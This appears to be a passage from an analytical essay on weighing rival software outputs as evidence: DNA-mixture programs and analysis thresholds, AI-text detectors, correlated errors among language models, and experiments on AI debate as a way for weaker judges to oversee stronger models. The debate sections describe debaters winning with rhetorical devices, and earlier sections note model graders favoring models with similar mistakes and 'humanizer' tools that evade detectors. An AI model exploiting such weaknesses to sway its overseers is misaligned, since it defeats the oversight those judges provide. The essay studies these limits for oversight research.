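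The gap was also spread very unevenly across the loci. In the 25-rfu run, two loci had ratios of about 1/45 and 1/32, which multiply to roughly 1/1,500. The other nineteen together contributed only a factor of about 85.

The assumed number of contributors also made a large difference. Thompson had suggested checking the result by assuming three people instead of two. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person even at 10 rfu, and ran the test only to show that adding a nonexistent contributor moves the ratio toward 1. The ratio came out at 1/4, which is almost no evidence. The comparison is rough because different groups made the two runs at 10 rfu, perhaps with different settings, but the ratios differ by a factor of more than a million.

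Even the figure of 24 depended on which value the laboratory chose to report. It reported the lower bound of STRmix's range, which is cautious when the ratio favors the prosecution. But when the ratio is below one, the lower bound is the most extreme value, as Thompson complained. In their letter, Kalafut and colleagues put the original result at 0.11, or about 1/9, which is probably the central estimate. They answer that STRmix gave its users only the lower bound, and that they knew of no guideline on which bound to report when the ratio is below one.

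### Should laboratories try several thresholds?

Thompson thinks that analysts with faint samples should repeat the analysis at different thresholds and report any large differences in the results. Kalafut and colleagues reply that this is "absolutely not our recommendation". A laboratory fixes its threshold when it validates its instruments, and analysts who experiment with other thresholds in live cases may end up choosing the one that gives the result they want. Repeating the analysis also leaves them with several likelihood ratios and no way to tell which is best.

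Kalafut and colleagues then use an old argument of Thompson's against him. In 2009 he had compared some DNA analysts to a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole, because they adjusted what counted as a match after seeing the suspect's profile. They say he suggested a lower threshold in the California case because he saw faint peaks that matched the accused. Thompson agrees that moving a threshold to get a particular answer is unethical, but says he wanted to know whether the result was robust. In any event, the rerun would have hurt the prosecution, because at 25 rfu the evidence that the DNA was not the defendant's became about 5,000 times stronger.

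A judge would want to know the range of answers, even though Kalafut and colleagues are right that it doesn't identify the correct one. Someone who hears only "24" doesn't know that a different threshold could have produced 3 or 30 million, and would probably treat the number as firmer than it is. The worry about shopping for results is serious, but a laboratory could address it by choosing which settings to try before it sees the suspect's profile, and then reporting every result.

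### How often the programs disagree

The two cases became known because the results were so far apart, so they can't show how common such gaps are. The best evidence on that comes from Virginia's state forensic laboratory. Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins ran both programs on 48 mock samples with two to four contributors and made 152 comparisons (*A tale of two PG systems*, 2024). They sorted each result as supporting a person's presence, not supporting it, or inconclusive. The two programs' results fell in the same category about 91 percent of the time.

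In 12 of the other 14 comparisons, one program was inconclusive and the other was not, as in *Hillary*. The programs contradicted each other in only two. Agreement was weakest for people who had left very little DNA, under 100 picograms. The correlation between the programs' results (R²) was above 88 percent overall and about 68 percent for these low-level contributors. When the researchers reran STRmix at 10 rfu on seven of the mixtures that had produced different conclusions, its results for the low-level contributors moved closer to TrueAllele's. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest, though Greenspoon and Schiermeier-Wood had earlier published a study of TrueAllele with Perlin.

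Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, has used the study as advertising. *TrueAllele v. Other Software* (2024), published by the company, highlights a badly degraded sample on which STRmix favored a person's presence at 75 rfu and his absence at 10 rfu. TrueAllele and a human reviewer also favored absence. The company doesn't say whether the person's DNA was in the sample, although the answer was known because the researchers had made the mixture. If his DNA was in it, the result at 75 rfu was correct.

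Other comparisons also find broad agreement. The Davis thesis got the facts of *Hillary* wrong, but its comparison is still useful. It applied STRmix to 36 mixtures that the Kern Regional Crime Laboratory had already analyzed with TrueAllele and found no statistically significant difference overall. An April 2026 review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, an open-source program, generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other.

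Averages like these can hide a few very large changes. Costa and colleagues took 154 mixtures from old Portuguese police cases, paired each with a single person's profile, and raised the threshold from 100 to 150 rfu. The ratio changed by less than a factor of ten for 81 percent of the two-person mixtures in EuroForMix and 92 percent in STRmix, and for 87 percent of the three-person mixtures in both. But in 1 to 3 percent of pairs, it changed by a factor of more than 10,000. The largest change, in STRmix, was from about 15,000 in favor of a person's presence to about 9 million against it.

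The threshold may not have caused that reversal. The result for the same pair of samples also reversed when Costa and colleagues set the drop-in rate to zero, which suggests that the program's random sampling had not settled on a stable answer. They confirmed this problem in a different pair, whose ratio had gone from 3.8 billion in favor to about 1 in 56 million against after a change in how STRmix models drop-in. Three repeat runs of each version, with no settings changed, gave very different answers. Longer runs can fix this. Before anyone explains why two programs disagree, they should check that each program gives similar results when rerun on the same samples with the same settings.

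### A test that could settle it

Kalafut and colleagues borrow an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. If two weather forecasters disagree about tomorrow, the disagreement shows only that forecasts can differ, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. The choice is easy if one has been right on 90 percent of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50 percent.

The analogy slightly understates how useful disagreement can be. In the California case, the gap led Thompson and people connected with both programs to examine a threshold that had discarded most of the chart. When two programs differ widely on a sample, the answer depends heavily on choices that the parties can identify. That is a good reason to be cautious about both numbers, but not a reason to prefer the second program's.

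Likelihood ratios also differ from forecasts of rain or sun in that two different ratios can both be right. Each ratio measures the strength of the data used to calculate it. Two doctors may reasonably give a patient different odds if only one of them has seen the X-ray. Similarly, 24 could be a fair reading of 24 peaks and 1.2 million a fair reading of 210. The important question is whether each program is *calibrated*, meaning that its ratios neither overstate nor understate the strength of its data. For example, a calibrated program gives a result of 1/24 to non-contributors 24 times as often as to contributors.

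Researchers can check this by making samples from known donors. Thompson agrees with Kalafut and colleagues on very little else, but they all say this is how to test whether a program or a threshold works well. PCAST reached the same view after meeting Buckleton and Perlin. It reported that Perlin had thought such tests unnecessary because, he believed, it was mathematically impossible for his software to implicate the wrong person. Perlin denies saying so and points out that he gave the council 34 validation studies. Buckleton, his competitor, was at the meeting and supports the council's account.

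The samples used in a validation have to resemble the one in dispute, and US courts have begun to enforce this. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, federal judges excluded results because the disputed samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026). But judges can do this only if the laboratory has stated a range. Jin and colleagues studied five laboratories' validation reports and found that all five could pass as meeting the national standard, although none set limits on use based on the errors in its tests. Two of the co-authors have testified for defendants, Dan Krane in *Hillary* and Nathaniel Adams in the New Jersey source-code cases, so they are not neutral. Anyone can check their findings against the reports, though.

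Public data are also scarce. When NIST released a draft of its review in 2021, it said there was not enough publicly available data to assess independently how reliable these methods are. It received 63 sets of comments, and says the final version, by Butler and colleagues, takes account of newer studies. That version lists 20 published comparisons of different programs, and its discussion of reliability ends with future tests on samples that resemble casework.

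For the California bag, a suitable test would begin with perhaps 300 two-person mixtures, as faint and degraded as the real one and processed by the same laboratory. Analysts who didn't know who had contributed would run STRmix at 40 rfu, STRmix at a lower threshold and TrueAllele at its usual settings, and compare each mixture with one contributor and several non-contributors. The results would show which method best separates contributors from non-contributors, and how often each excludes a real contributor.

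A test on 300 contributors could not confirm a figure like 1.2 million, because even a perfect score would leave room for an error rate of about 1 percent. Perlin and colleagues give TrueAllele's result a false-negative rate of 1 in 222 million, but that number comes from the program's own statistical model, since nobody has run hundreds of millions of tests. But a test on 300 contributors could show that such a figure is wrong. If TrueAllele is calibrated, a real contributor should get a ratio of 1 in 1.2 million or lower at most once in 1.2 million tries, so the chance of seeing it even once among 300 contributors is no more than 1 in 4,000. One such result would be enough to stop a careful judge from accepting the number without question.

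## How much a second model's answer adds

Tests on samples with known contents can show how often each of two programs errs. A decider weighing both outputs also needs to know how often the programs err on the same cases, and how the party offering the second output chose it. If the programs tend to make the same errors, or the party chose the output because it was favorable, the second answer can add little evidence even when the program that produced it is accurate.

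The earlier arithmetic on the student's essay multiplied the two detectors' likelihood ratios, which is correct only if their errors are independent. The general rule takes the first answer into account:

weight of second output = P(second output | first output, machine wrote it) ÷ P(second output | first output, student wrote it)

The vertical bar means "given". If the university's program flagged the essay and the student's did not, the top of the fraction is the share of rightly flagged essays that her program leaves unflagged, and the bottom is the same share for wrongly flagged essays. The panel multiplies the odds it held after the first output by this fraction.

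### Two detectors that share mistakes

Suppose again that each program flags 80 of every 100 machine-written essays and 4 of every 100 human ones, and that 2,000 of 10,000 essays are machine-written. The university's program flags 1,600 machine-written essays and 320 human ones, so the odds that a flagged essay is machine-written are 5 to 1.

If the programs err independently, the student's program also flags 1,280 of those 1,600 essays and about 13 of the 320. A second flag therefore raises the odds to 100 to 1, while a contrary result lowers them to almost even, as in the earlier example.

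Now suppose that they share errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models err on exactly the same cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both programs wrongly flag 2.08 percent of human essays, compared with 0.16 percent if the errors were independent. The student's program now flags 166 of the 320 human essays that the university's program flagged and clears the other 154. It flags 1,440 of the 1,600 machine-written ones and clears 160.

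| Correlation between errors | Odds after a second flag | Odds after a contrary result | Chance that the rival clears a wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | about even | 96% |
| 0.5 | 8.7 to 1 | about even | 48% |
| 0.9 | 5.4 to 1 | about even | 10% |

When the programs are correlated, their agreement adds almost no confirmation. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel that treats them as independent will think the odds are 100 to 1 when they are less than 9 to 1.

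A contrary result is as strong as evidence as it was before, because in this example the correlation makes it rarer by the same proportion for honest and dishonest students. But an honest student's chance of getting one falls from 96 percent to 48 percent, and to 10 percent if the programs are close copies.

### How often language models fail together

Many rival models are general-purpose language models, and researchers have measured how often such models share errors on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, whereas choosing among the wrong options at random would produce a match 33 percent of the time. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts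 the figure at 87 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models tend to make more similar mistakes. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so raw agreement can't show this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that removes this chance agreement and checks whether the wrong answers match. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Accuracy still helps, because two models that are rarely wrong will rarely both be wrong on the same question, but the errors that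 remain are harder for a second model to catch.

Goel and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If a panel asks a third model to choose between two conflicting outputs, that model could therefore favor the output of whichever model makes mistakes more like its own.

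Using another company's model helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the models share a family.

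A different brand name may be even weaker evidence that a second model's answer is independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Adding more models runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a formula from survey statistics converts that into an equivalent number of independent votes:

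effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

This gives 2.2 votes for nine models and 1.4 for two, so at that correlation the second model adds less than half a vote. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent models of the same accuracy. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed widely about many of the sentences.

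The result is similar in mathematics, where answers are clearer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. Testing models in pairs can therefore miss hard cases on which they all fail, like the five contracts that all six of Arbel and Hoffman's models got wrong.

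Taking a vote doesn't fix this. In the Colombian study, 15 models voting together got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A lawyer who consulted all of them would nearly always have the correct answer in her files, but a court couldn't tell from the outputs which one it was.

Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong key makes every model look wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of numerical estimates. About 5.5 percent of the answers in the key looked doubtful, and dropping those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent.

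### What current AI-text detectors get wrong

In a 2023 Stanford study, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays on average, and that all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged only about three. A student wrongly flagged by one detector who checked the other six could easily have been flagged by all of them.

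The leading commercial detectors have improved greatly since then. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015 and on AI rewrites of those papers. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested a later version of Pangram on older abstracts and on rewrites by 23 models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a smaller test on a mix of genres.

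| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 19% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 44% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 80%, depending on the AI model |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 each | 0 of 200 each |

Detectors now miss AI text much more often than they falsely flag human text, and how often they miss it depends on how the writer used the AI. Karr and colleagues found that when a model wrote a new abstract from the full paper, Pangram missed 3 percent and GPTZero missed 16 percent. When the model only polished the existing abstract, the miss rates were 36 and 62 percent. Both detectors missed at least 96 percent of text run through a "humanizer", a program sold to disguise AI text.

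The bias against non-native writers also seems much smaller in the best detectors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from applicants to an American master's program. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

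In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free, publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none, RADAR flagged 88 percent and Log-rank flagged all of them. But Nakajima and Mizuno found that Binoculars missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every AI model they tried, so its failure to flag a student's work is weak evidence that the student wrote it.

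A "human" result from GPTZero may do little to rebut a Pangram flag for AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified 108 articles as human in a test on 500 news articles that Pangram had flagged. If nearly all of Pangram's flags were right, GPTZero contradicts a correct flag about one time in five, so a "human" result can lower the odds of AI use by a factor of about five at most.

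Suppose Pangram wrongly flags one human essay in 1,000, five times the rate Nakajima and Mizuno observed, and catches two-thirds of AI-written ones. If the odds that an essay is AI-written start at 1 to 4, a Pangram flag raises them to about 165 to 1. A contrary result from GPTZero still leaves them at about 35 to 1.

Those odds depend heavily on whether error rates from scientific abstracts hold for student essays. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to flag 1 percent of human text in a benchmark. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of those entirely in English and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. A student whose essay mixes languages should ask how often the university's detector errs on essays like hers before she looks for a second detector.

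Both detectors could also be right that the student used AI even though she broke no rules. In the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts that an AI had only polished. If the university allows students to use AI for polishing, a second flag adds almost nothing to the case for misconduct, because it would be just as likely if she had followed the rules.

Visokay and colleagues also measured how far detectors' errors overlap, using 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. They compared the open version of Pangram, which was trained on labeled human and AI text, with Binoculars, which uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. For this pair, a false flag from one did not make a false flag from the other more likely. However,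 their misses on AI-written text were correlated, at 0.27 and 0.18 on two benchmarks.

Detectors from the same company overlapped more in the AI texts they missed, but not in their false flags. Pangram 4, the company's newer commercial detector, missed 36 percent of the AI texts that the open version had missed and only 4 percent of those the open version had caught. It repeated none of the open version's 1,593 false flags in a sample of old pages. A student wrongly flagged by a weak detector may therefore do better with a more accurate one from the same company than with an unrelated one that seldom flags anything.

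### Picking the favorable output

So far the student has chosen her program before knowing its answer. Suppose instead that an AI wrote her essay and she tries ten independent detectors, each of which wrongly clears such essays 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one clears hers is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent.

At least one of the ten detectors would almost certainly clear a human-written essay, so finding at least one clearance has a likelihood ratio of about 0.65. A clearance from a single detector chosen beforehand has a ratio of about 0.1. If the odds against her start at 5 to 1, the first result leaves them above 3 to 1 and the second lowers them to about 1 to 2, although the panel would see the same printout in both cases.

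Shared errors limit how much someone can gain by shopping among detectors, because ten detectors that always miss the same essays offer no more chances of a favorable result than one. Detectors that make different errors are better at exposing each other's mistakes, but they also offer more of these chances.

Institutions can also run several detectors and report only the result that supports their case. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each AI model, and set each to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. When they counted a flag from any of the 23, they wrongly flagged 11.9 percent. Independent errors would have produced about 21 percent, but some of the detectors' errors overlapped, which lowered the rate. Even so, a university that ran all 23 and showed the student only the one that flagged her would understate the risk of error twelvefold.

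With a language model, a party can try different wordings as well as different programs. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi gave models five legal questions and reworded each 2,000 times, extending an earlier test by Arbel and Hoffman that used 20 rewordings per question. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), Choi found the answers unreliable when the wording changed, in ways that differed between models. Answers also varied with a model's training and with the method used to turn its output into a verdict. If only 2 percent of wordings produce the answer a lawyer wants, she has an 87 percent chance of finding one within 100 tries.

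A person contesting a decision may be able to get a different answer from a model without changing the wording of the question. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that language models often gave the same text different scores on different runs.

Courts have long had this problem with human experts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes experts who lean toward their own side, perhaps without realizing it, from outliers whose unusual but sincere views happen to suit a client. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment that isolated the first effect. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

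Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defense experts. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that the effect grows when there is more to criticize in the evidence.

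A detector's score doesn't depend on who is paying for it, although a chatbot's answer may change if the prompt reveals which side is asking. But the person who chooses the program and its settings can be as partisan as any other expert. Software also makes outliers much cheaper to find. A lawyer looking for a sympathetic psychiatrist has to approach each one and pay for an opinion, and others may hear about the search, whereas she can run a thousand prompts overnight for a few dollars.

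### Remedies

The most direct way to deal with shopping for a favorable output is to require each side to record every run and disclose the record. The expert in *Weber* did not keep one. A panel that saw nine flags and one clearance would draw the right conclusion. But nobody can easily tell whether a student pasted her essay into six other websites. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer can also have a consulting expert try many models without disclosing the results, because the rules on exchanging evidence usually protect the work of experts who will not testify.

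A complete record also needs careful reading, because repeated runs of one model are not independent opinions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question and setup, and found that a model's agreement with itself did not reliably indicate that it was correct. Models from different providers also made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

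If the program and settings are fixed before anyone runs them, no one needs to police disclosure. If the panel runs the test itself, the student's clearance again has a ratio of about 0.1. But a student who was allowed to choose the detector and had used Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model, could name Pangram 3.3.2, which missed 80 percent of that model's rewrites. If the university announced its choice before students started writing, they could revise their drafts until they passed. The panel would do better to draw a detector at random from a short list of validated ones after the student has submitted the essay.

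That list would soon go out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on earlier Meta models caught more than 99 percent of rewrites by the last Meta model before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8 percent of rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 of its detector on September 30, 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished testing it.

If the parties fix a single prompt for a language model in advance, neither can shop for a favorable answer, but the prompt's wording may be unusual. They could instead agree on 50 wordings and report how the answers divide. A split of 48 to 2 would show that the answer depends little on phrasing, though the 48 matching answers could still be wrong.

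The remaining remedy is to choose a rival with different training data and a different design. For detectors, this is supported by the finding that Pangram's and Binoculars' false flags are nearly independent, but the rival must also be accurate enough for its clearance to count as evidence. Among language models, the maker's name is a poor guide to how much two models differ, so it is better to run both on cases with known answers and count how often the rival corrects the contested system's mistakes. Universities already have suitable cases in essays that students submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

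The main obstacle is that there are few mistakes to study. If a detector wrongly flags one essay in 5,000, a university would need 250,000 old essays to collect about 50 false flags. It would need still more to learn whether the rival detector also wrongly flags the student's kind of writing, since two detectors can err independently overall and still both tend to flag, for example, formulaic lab reports.

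Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some of the errors that two language models share when judging factual claims, even when nobody knows the right answers. The tester asks both models about a statement and its opposite, for example whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do so on the same pair, they share an error. In their experiments, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false statements that two models' written answers both accepted. In the rest, at least one model also rejected the true statement, and a tester who doesn't know which statement is true can't distinguish that from a correct answer.

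## Whether argument between AI systems helps a less able judge

If two detectors give only their results, a panel has no reasons to check, but a language model can explain why another system's answer is wrong and respond when the other side replies. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied whether a judge who knows less than two AI systems can find the truth by listening to them argue for opposite answers, a method they call *AI debate*. They mainly want to train AI systems on questions that people can't grade unaided, but their experiments also come closest to testing rival models in a hearing.

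### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play each other repeatedly.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when neither side thinks another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the two sides thought most likely to decide the matter, rather than every argument about Alaska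 and Bali.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the human with a simple, fast program H that answers yes or no. Working alone, H can solve only easy problems (the class P). If someone hands it a proposed solution to check, it can handle the harder class NP. With an opponent who may reply, Alice wins on question q if

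∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some argument x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further exchange adds another layer. If the number of exchanges can grow in step with the size of the question, perfect play lets H decide anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can help a less able judge. Alice says how many primes there are below a million, and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The example assumes that the judge checks perfectly every time and that Bob always knows which half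 is wrong. In practice, human judges make mistakes and opponents miss errors.

The 2018 experiment used pictures of handwritten digits and no language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

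Those results depended on making the liar name its false digit in advance, so the classifier had to compare only two digits. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest side's success rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues twice tested whether short debates between people help a judge answer hard reading-comprehension questions, and found no significant improvement. Those judges could look at the text for up to 90 seconds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions about science fiction stories but let each debate run until the judge was ready to decide. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers, one of them correct. The judge could see only their arguments and short quotations from it,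 which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent with one adviser, although they saw only about 3.5 percent of the story in the average debate. In 52 percent of the cases where a judge was wrong after hearing a single adviser, the reason was that the adviser had withheld the key evidence, which an opponent who had read the story could have quoted. When GPT-4 was the debater and adviser, debate had no advantage, and judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated itself.

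Within a year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results on the same kind of questions with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges got 88 percent right after a debate, 78 percent with a single adviser and 60 percent with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 percent.

In that experiment, a model wrote sixteen drafts of each argument and the software kept the most persuasive, much as a lawyer might try many prompts and keep the best answer. As the arguments became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate when both sides used the technique and less accurate when they heard only one adviser. This is some evidence that an opponent can limit the harm from one side selecting its most persuasive argument, at least when both sides can quote the same text.

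Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Without them, judges were less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. AI judges did best when they saw the quotations without any argument. Khan and colleagues expect debate to be useful mainly where the debaters can point to evidence that the judge can verify.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI systems as both debaters and judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every type of task, but the adviser was wrong half the time and so was easy to beat. Compared with judges who answered alone, judges who heard a debate did better when the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see. When judges and debaters had the same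 information, debate helped a little or not at all, and it made some judges worse. Judges who could read the article themselves did better than those who heard a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen, as an institution's system would. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing when this answer was wrong, but also somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right.

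### Contested facts and newer models

Judges of those stories started with no opinion about the answer, whereas a disciplinary panel usually knows about the flag before the student says anything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single AI adviser.

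The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Only 49 percent of those judges kept the correct answer after hearing it argue against them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as these judges. A panel that has only the university's program to rely on is in that position too.

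In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and 507 human participants. It covered scientific topics that few participants knew, such as supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged. However, the debate group happened to start well below the other group. The nine-point difference in their final scores could be due to chance, because the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people.

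| Experiment with human judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 50% → 74% | 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 50% → 80% | 50% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

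The first number in each pair is accuracy without any AI argument or, for Michael and colleagues, the accuracy expected from guessing. Debate helps people in most of these experiments, but their final accuracy is much lower on contested or unfamiliar facts than on stories with quotations. In Carro and colleagues' study, even judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were wrong a quarter of the time.

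Replacing the human judge with an AI system is even riskier. Among the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested without a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Most of the others showed no clear change.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers did not assign any model an answer to defend. Judges were scored on how well they recognized right and wrong solutions, with equal weight given to each. Adding the critic raised this score in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points depending on the models and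 the prompt. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

In the two combinations that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and summarized its view as testimony when they should have tested it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, so this pattern is only a promising hypothesis. But the same danger exists in any hearing where a panel weighs two programs' conclusions without looking at the essay.

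### Guilt, innocence and rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a trial. AI debaters accused different suspects in four detective stories with known solutions, and 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while the facts of the story stayed the same.

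These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the opponent could reply. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect of average rhetoric might be smaller, though debaters trained to win might have a larger effect.

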